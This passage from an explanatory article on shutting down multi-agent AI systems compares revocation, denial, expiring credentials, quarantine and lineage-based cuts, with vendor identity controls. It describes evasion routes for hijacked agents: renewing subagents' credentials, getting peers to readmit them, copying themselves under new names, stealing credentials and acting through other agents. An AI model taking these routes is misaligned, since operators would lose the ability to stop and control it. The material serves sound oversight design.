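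The optimized cut first blocks more than it needs to. Once every site has confirmed the blocks and the central log has caught up, it works out what must stay blocked and releases the rest. This works because Airlock distinguishes temporary holds, which it can release just as it can release denials, from permanent revocations. If confirmations or logs are missing, Airlock releases nothing.

Zhan and colleagues compared these responses with the controls in A2A and LangGraph. The table shows how often each control prevented all further harm after the alert and how much of the at-risk healthy work the system kept without redoing it.

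| Control | Runs without further harm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. In a smart-home test with real language models, a wrong calendar entry reached agents that prepared meeting rooms. Airlock's two responses, full quarantine and an optimized cut, both stopped every wrong action after the alert. Full quarantine also stopped the assistant that answered questions about the day's schedule, while the optimized cut let it answer five of six questions correctly.

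In this comparison, the researchers supplied the alerts and the correct source of the fault. Airlock assumes that agents aren't trying to evade it, so the results don't show how it would perform against a hijacked orchestrator. Airlock also depends on a central log that can't yet keep up with large systems. With 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, the log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. In the large-scale tests, which used 16 to 63 sites, only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.

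### Credentials that lapse unless a parent renews them

Fences and gates can't block anything until a shutdown message reaches them, but credentials that expire unless regularly renewed need no such message. Deochake proposed a system that uses these credentials for groups of AI agents in *Heartbeat-bound hierarchical credentials* (May 2026), where the heartbeat is the parent's regular renewal. Zhu and Wang note that such credentials limit how long authority lasts after contact with the controller is lost.

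Suppose a subagent's credential lasts 60 seconds and its orchestrator renews it every 20. If the operator shuts down the orchestrator, the renewals stop and the credential expires within 60 seconds, even if nobody can reach the subagent. In a deeper tree, if each subagent could give its own subagents 60-second credentials right up until its own expired, three layers could take up to three minutes to stop. A rule that no subagent's credential may outlast its parent's would keep the limit at 60 seconds.

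The method works when an orchestrator has crashed or lost its connection, but a hijacked orchestrator can keep renewing its subagents' credentials. The operator must then stop renewing the orchestrator's own credential, which ends the subagents' access only if their credentials depend on it. A network fault that interrupts renewals also stops healthy subagents, so shorter credential lifetimes make shutdown faster but accidental interruptions more likely.

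A credential's expiry doesn't stop work that a service has already accepted. If the export service checked the subagent's credential when the subagent scheduled the job and doesn't check again at midnight, the export runs even though the credential expired long before. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore counts expiry as evidence of a shutdown only where the service has a reliable clock and the expiry applies to all the work that came from the credential. Expiry also leaves no denial on record, so another agent with the right to delegate can issue the subagent a new credential, just as C could restore E's access after a cascading revoke.

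## Deletion, reassignment and denial applied to one tree of subagents

The operations are easier to compare when all of them run on the same tree. The scenario here is hypothetical, and its outcomes follow from the published definitions. Paula owns a database of customer records and authorizes an orchestrator, O, to read it. O starts two subagents, A and B. A starts C and D, and B also delegates to C, so C has two sources of authority. (These letters are agents, not the database users of the running example.)

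| Grant | Grantor | Recipient | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Paula | O | 10 |
| g2 | O | A | 20 |
| g3 | O | B | 30 |
| g4 | A | C | 40 |
| g5 | A | D | 50 |
| g6 | B | C | 60 |

O, A and B have the grant option, while C and D can only read. At time 70, Paula sees A sending records to an unfamiliar address and wants to stop it at once.

### Five ways to halt A

O can revoke A's authority with cascade. This deletes g2, g4 and g5, since every chain to g4 and g5 runs through g2. D stops, but C continues because B authorized it too.

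If O revokes A's authorization without cascade, only A stops. O takes over both grants that A made, so D continues doing whatever A told it to do, with O now recorded as its grantor.

Paula can instead deny A. Under the 1997 model, this blocks g2 and leaves the other grants usable, so O, B, C and D keep working.

To stop A's subagents as well, Paula can deny A, C and D by name. C then has to stop its work for B too, because a denial blocks every grant its target holds.

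The last option is to block everything that derives from A's authority. The 1997 model has no command for this, but the owner's denial of A has this effect under the safe definition of Cramer and colleagues. The system can work out the result quickly because the denial comes from the owner. Chains through A no longer count, so D stops, while C still has the chain Paula–O–B–C.

| Operation | Agents that can still read | Who can readmit the halted agents | Steps to resume | Who is on record |
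|---|---|---|---|---|
| O revokes from A with cascade | O, B, C | Paula, O or B | O grants to A, then A to C and D | O for B, B for C, nobody for A or D |
| O revokes from A without cascade | O, B, C, D | Paula, O or B | O grants to A | O for B, C and D, and B also for C |
| Paula denies A | O, B, C, D | only Paula | Paula lifts one denial | Paula for the denial, the original grantors for the grants |
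| Paula denies A, C and D | O, B | only Paula | Paula lifts three denials | Paula for the denials, the original grantors for the grants |
| Paula blocks everything derived from A | O, B, C | only Paula for A; Paula, O or B for D | Paula lifts one denial | Paula for the denial, the original grantors for the grants |

The cascade and the block on everything derived from A leave the same three agents working, but only Paula can readmit A once the block is in place. After the cascade, B can readmit A with a single grant, and a hijacked A might get B to do so just by sending it a message.

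Deletion also depends on O's cooperation, since only a grantor can revoke a grant in the 1997 model. If O is also hijacked or doesn't respond, Paula can revoke O's authority with cascade, but this stops all five agents. To spare B and C, she needs three commands, compared with one for denying A. She revokes O's privilege without cascade, which makes her the grantor to A and B, then revokes A's privilege with cascade, and finally grants O the privilege again. O can't read the records in the meantime, and Paula remains B's grantor afterwards.

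When the revoker, O, is an AI agent, reassignment makes it D's grantor, but nobody can hold it to account as they could an employee. One remedy is to record a responsible person separately. Microsoft says its Entra Agent ID product, which gives AI agents their own identities, requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose and for decisions about keeping it. If D had a sponsor, that sponsor would still be on record after O took over the grant.

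### The case for denying A

Paula has to act before she knows what happened. The unfamiliar address may belong to an attacker or to a new backup service that nobody told her about. If it is the backup service, she lifts the denial and A resumes with its grants intact. Because a mistaken denial is so easy to reverse, she can deny A on weaker evidence than she would need to delete a branch.

A program that manages workers may respond to a failed worker by authorizing it again. After a deletion, O's new grant to A would unintentionally undo the halt, but with Paula's denial in place, the grant has no effect. O could still start a new subagent with A's instructions, and a denial that names only A wouldn't cover it.

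Keeping g4 and g5 on record also lets an investigator see which agents A authorized and when. After a cascade deletes them, the investigator needs a separate log, which may be less informative. According to Microsoft, when Entra deletes agent identities in a cascade, its audit log lists the actor as "Delete Agent Identities Task", an internal process. To learn who ordered the deletion, the investigator has to find the earlier entry for the parent.

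### The case against it

A denial on A alone may not stop the harm. If A has already told D to send out the records, D can still send them.

Denying the subagents by name works only if Paula's list is complete. Suppose D did have the grant option and started another subagent, E, just before the denials took effect. E isn't on the list, so it can still read the records. A person may need minutes to compile the list, and agents can make it out of date in seconds. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026), a proposed standard for agents' identity records, similarly objects that incomplete lists of forbidden tool actions give false assurance.

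Whether a denial lasts also depends on who issued it. If B had issued the denial against A, and O later revoked B's authority with cascade because B had finished its task, the denial would disappear and A could read the records again.

The rule of Bertino and colleagues also lets agents issue denials against each other. A hijacked A could deny both O and B and shut down the rest of the project. This is a reason not to let every agent that can delegate also issue denials.

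### The case for deleting A's grants

Deletion leaves less to store and review. Without it, blocked grants and old denials would pile up under an orchestrator that starts hundreds of short-lived subagents a day, and somebody would have to decide which still matter. In Microsoft Entra, disabled agent identities count toward the customer's quota. Deleted identities are kept for 30 days and also count during that time, unless an administrator permanently deletes them sooner.

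Deletion also prevents a branch from being restored by accident. If Paula blocks everything derived from A, D's dormant grant takes effect again as soon as she lifts the block, whereas after a cascading deletion A has to authorize each subagent again.

Once Paula's denial is in place, O can also revoke A's blocked grant with cascade. This deletes D's grant, but the denial stays because it depends only on Paula's authority. A therefore remains excluded even if B grants it the privilege again. But Paula can no longer restore the branch by lifting the denial, and the investigator loses g4 and g5 unless someone has copied them first.

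### Copies, replacements and late starters

A denial that names A works only if A keeps its identity. Some agents can edit their own code, start a modified successor or make several copies of themselves. If a copy of A registers under a new name, Paula's denial doesn't cover it. Denying A's exact code would block identical copies, but not a copy with even a small edit. It would also block B if B were running the same code for legitimate work.

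In their October paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang therefore attach the refusal to ancestry. Each version of an agent receives an identity based on its software, its single parent and a fresh serial number, so even an identical copy counts as a new agent. Its record carries its own mark and the marks of all its ancestors:

marks(*g*) = marks(parent of *g*) ∪ {the mark of *g*}

When an operator cuts a version, its mark goes into a permanent set called Cut. The system refuses any new action by *g* if any member of marks(*g*) is in Cut.

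Suppose V2 succeeds a first version, V1, and then splits into V3 and V4. If the operator cuts off V2, the system refuses V2, V3 and V4. Later descendants also carry V2's mark, so the operator doesn't need a current list of them. Cutting off V3 instead would leave V4 working.

Copying raises a further problem because each copy can look harmless on its own. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent that may spend 100 units makes two copies. If each inherits the full allowance, they can spend 200 together. Under their protocol, the copies must share whatever the original has left, and the original loses its authority in the same step. A party outside the proposer's control must approve the change, so an agent can't approve its own successor.

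Zhu and Wang compared several rules on 32 cases, 14 of which the system should allow and 18 of which it should refuse.

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Keep accepting a session while it remains live | 14 of 32 |
| Refuse any agent whose code has changed | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke along the delegation path | 23 of 32 |
| Check each successor against its parent's limits | 29 of 32 |
| The full protocol | 32 of 32 |

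The rule closest to a cascade, revoking along the delegation path, failed on nine cases involving weakened controls, copies, overlapping versions or a return to old software. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simplified rules, so the scores show which problems each rule does not cover, but not how often those problems occur.

The protocol covers successive versions of an agent, so it doesn't fit Paula's tree directly. A version that splits always stops, whereas A keeps working after starting C and D. The protocol also allows only one parent, so it can't include C. Even for versions of an agent, it works only if every copy registers and every important action passes through a check. A copy that steals B's credentials would appear to be B. A cut is permanent, so Paula couldn't use one for a suspension she might want to lift.

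### Naming an agent, a lineage or a root

A denial that names the agent suits a case where A itself is the problem. It applies to A whichever grant A relies on, including a later one from B, but it does not affect A's subagents.

If A's instructions or choice of subagents are the problem, Paula needs to name A's lineage. She then has to decide whether to stop C, which descends from both A and B. A strict rule stops any agent with A among its ancestors, including C. A more lenient rule, like VERA's, lets C continue because B also authorized it, but C may still be carrying out A's instructions. If A was hijacked, Paula would do better to stop C first and let B restart it with fresh instructions.

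A root is an original source of authority, such as Paula's grant to O. Refusing everything that relies on this grant needs no list and no knowledge of the tree, but it also stops O and B. In the September paper by Zhu and Wang, an agent's record lists every minimal set of roots that would be enough to authorize it. C's record would be:

support(C) = {{Paula's grant to O}}

C has two parents but only one root, so when Paula retires that root, C has nothing to switch to. Now suppose that Paula had issued separate root grants, *r*₁ for A's branch and *r*₂ for B's:

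support(C) = {{*r*₁}, {*r*₂}}

She could then retire *r*₁. A and D would stop, and C could switch to *r*₂ for work that B's authority covers. If C needed approval from both branches, its record would be {{*r*₁, *r*₂}}, and retiring either root would stop C.

Separate roots therefore let Paula stop a branch without listing its members, but she has to set them up before anything goes wrong. O also can't open a new branch that can be stopped separately without asking Paula for another root.

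### Disabled and deleted identities

Current identity products already distinguish disabling an identity, which is reversible, from deleting it. In Microsoft Entra, administrators create agent identities from a blueprint, a template that also serves as their parent record. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* states that a disabled agent cannot authenticate or receive tokens (temporary credentials), but its identity and metadata are kept.

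Deleting a blueprint works like a cascading revoke, because Entra also deletes every agent identity created from it. But it is a poor emergency stop because, according to Microsoft, the background task that deletes the child identities may run hours or days later. If an administrator restores the blueprint's main record before the task runs, the children are unaffected. After that, the administrator has to restore each child separately.

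The blueprint tree also differs from the delegation tree Paula cares about, because it shows which template each agent came from. If A and B came from the same blueprint, deleting it would remove both, but D would survive if it came from a different one.

An administrator can also block all agent identities in the organization with a single access policy, which covers agents created later without the administrator having to list them. But Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to run agents under ordinary application identities, where they are harder to tell apart from other software. A policy that names only agent identities would not block those agents.

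In Entra, sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner, who handles its technical administration, or an administrator can enable it again. One passage in Microsoft's documentation still lists enabling among the sponsors' powers, but the wording that Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) recorded in September excludes it. This arrangement limits the misuse possible in the 1997 model, where only the issuer can lift a denial. A sponsor can still disable an agent without good reason, but someone else can reverse the decision. Owners can be programs as well as people, so an organization that wants a person to approve every restart has to check who the owners are.

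Okta, another company that sells identity software, requires administrators to deactivate an agent before deleting it. According to Okta, deactivation leaves the agent's ownership and credentials in place. Okta also describes a "kill switch" that an administrator has to carry out manually, by disabling the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Even then, existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them. Microsoft says existing tokens also keep working until they expire after an application is deactivated in Entra. For agents whose requests pass through Okta's Agent Gateway, the gateway refuses a deactivated agent's tokens even if they haven't expired.

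Standards for moving agent records between services are still at an early stage. SCIM is an established protocol that companies use to create, update and remove user accounts in other services. In *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026) propose a record for AI agents with a required true-or-false field called "active". Each service decides what the field means, so setting it to false won't necessarily stop an agent in the same way everywhere.

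Kushwaha's draft would add states that say more about the reason for the stop and whether it is final:

| State | Can the agent return? | What happens to its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | yes | the service should revoke or suspend them |
| Quarantined | yes, after a review | the service must revoke them |
| Archived | no | the service must revoke them |

Quarantine suits A because it blocks all access and freezes the agent's record, including its links to owners and child agents, so investigators can see the record as it was when the problem was discovered. Kushwaha argues that agents need this state more than people do, because a compromised agent can keep acting at machine speed while administrators decide how to respond.

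An archived identity can never become active again, but the service should keep its record for audits, including who changed the state and when. This combines the finality of deletion with the evidence that a denial preserves. If the organization still needs the agent's function, it has to create a new identity, which prevents anyone from quietly restoring authority that the organization withdrew for good reason. The draft lists "parentDecommissioned" as a possible reason for a change but doesn't require services to quarantine or archive an agent's children along with it. Both drafts are individual proposals that the Internet Engineering Task Force hasn't adopted.

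### A denied agent can keep computing

None of these operations necessarily stops A's program. After Paula's denial, an attempt to read the database fails, but the program can pass the error to the language model, which may generate another approach. A can continue for hours, running up costs and trying any tools the denial doesn't cover.

A also keeps the records it has already read, and it can analyze them or ask B for more. B still has access, so a denial on A can't stop B from fetching records for A. Zhu and Wang allow for this in their threat model, where a hostile agent may keep planning and running code. Their protocol guarantees only that the checks block its protected actions.

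To stop A's reasoning, Paula must also cut off its access to the model. If A uses a model through an outside service, she can revoke or deny the credential for that service, as long as A doesn't share it with B. Scripts that A has already written may still run, so she also has to stop the process or the machine. Okta's controls don't do this. Okta notes that deleting an agent removes it from Okta but not from the provider's application where it was built.

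Stopping only the process is just as incomplete, because grant g2 would still be valid and O could start A again. A process that is still running doesn't prove that the halt failed, since C may be working legitimately on B's authority.

Paula should therefore deny A before stopping its machine. Otherwise, O could restart A with its old grant before the denial is in place. Work that other services have already accepted needs the fences and gates described earlier. If she can pause the machine instead of shutting it down, she preserves A's working memory, which may show where the records went.
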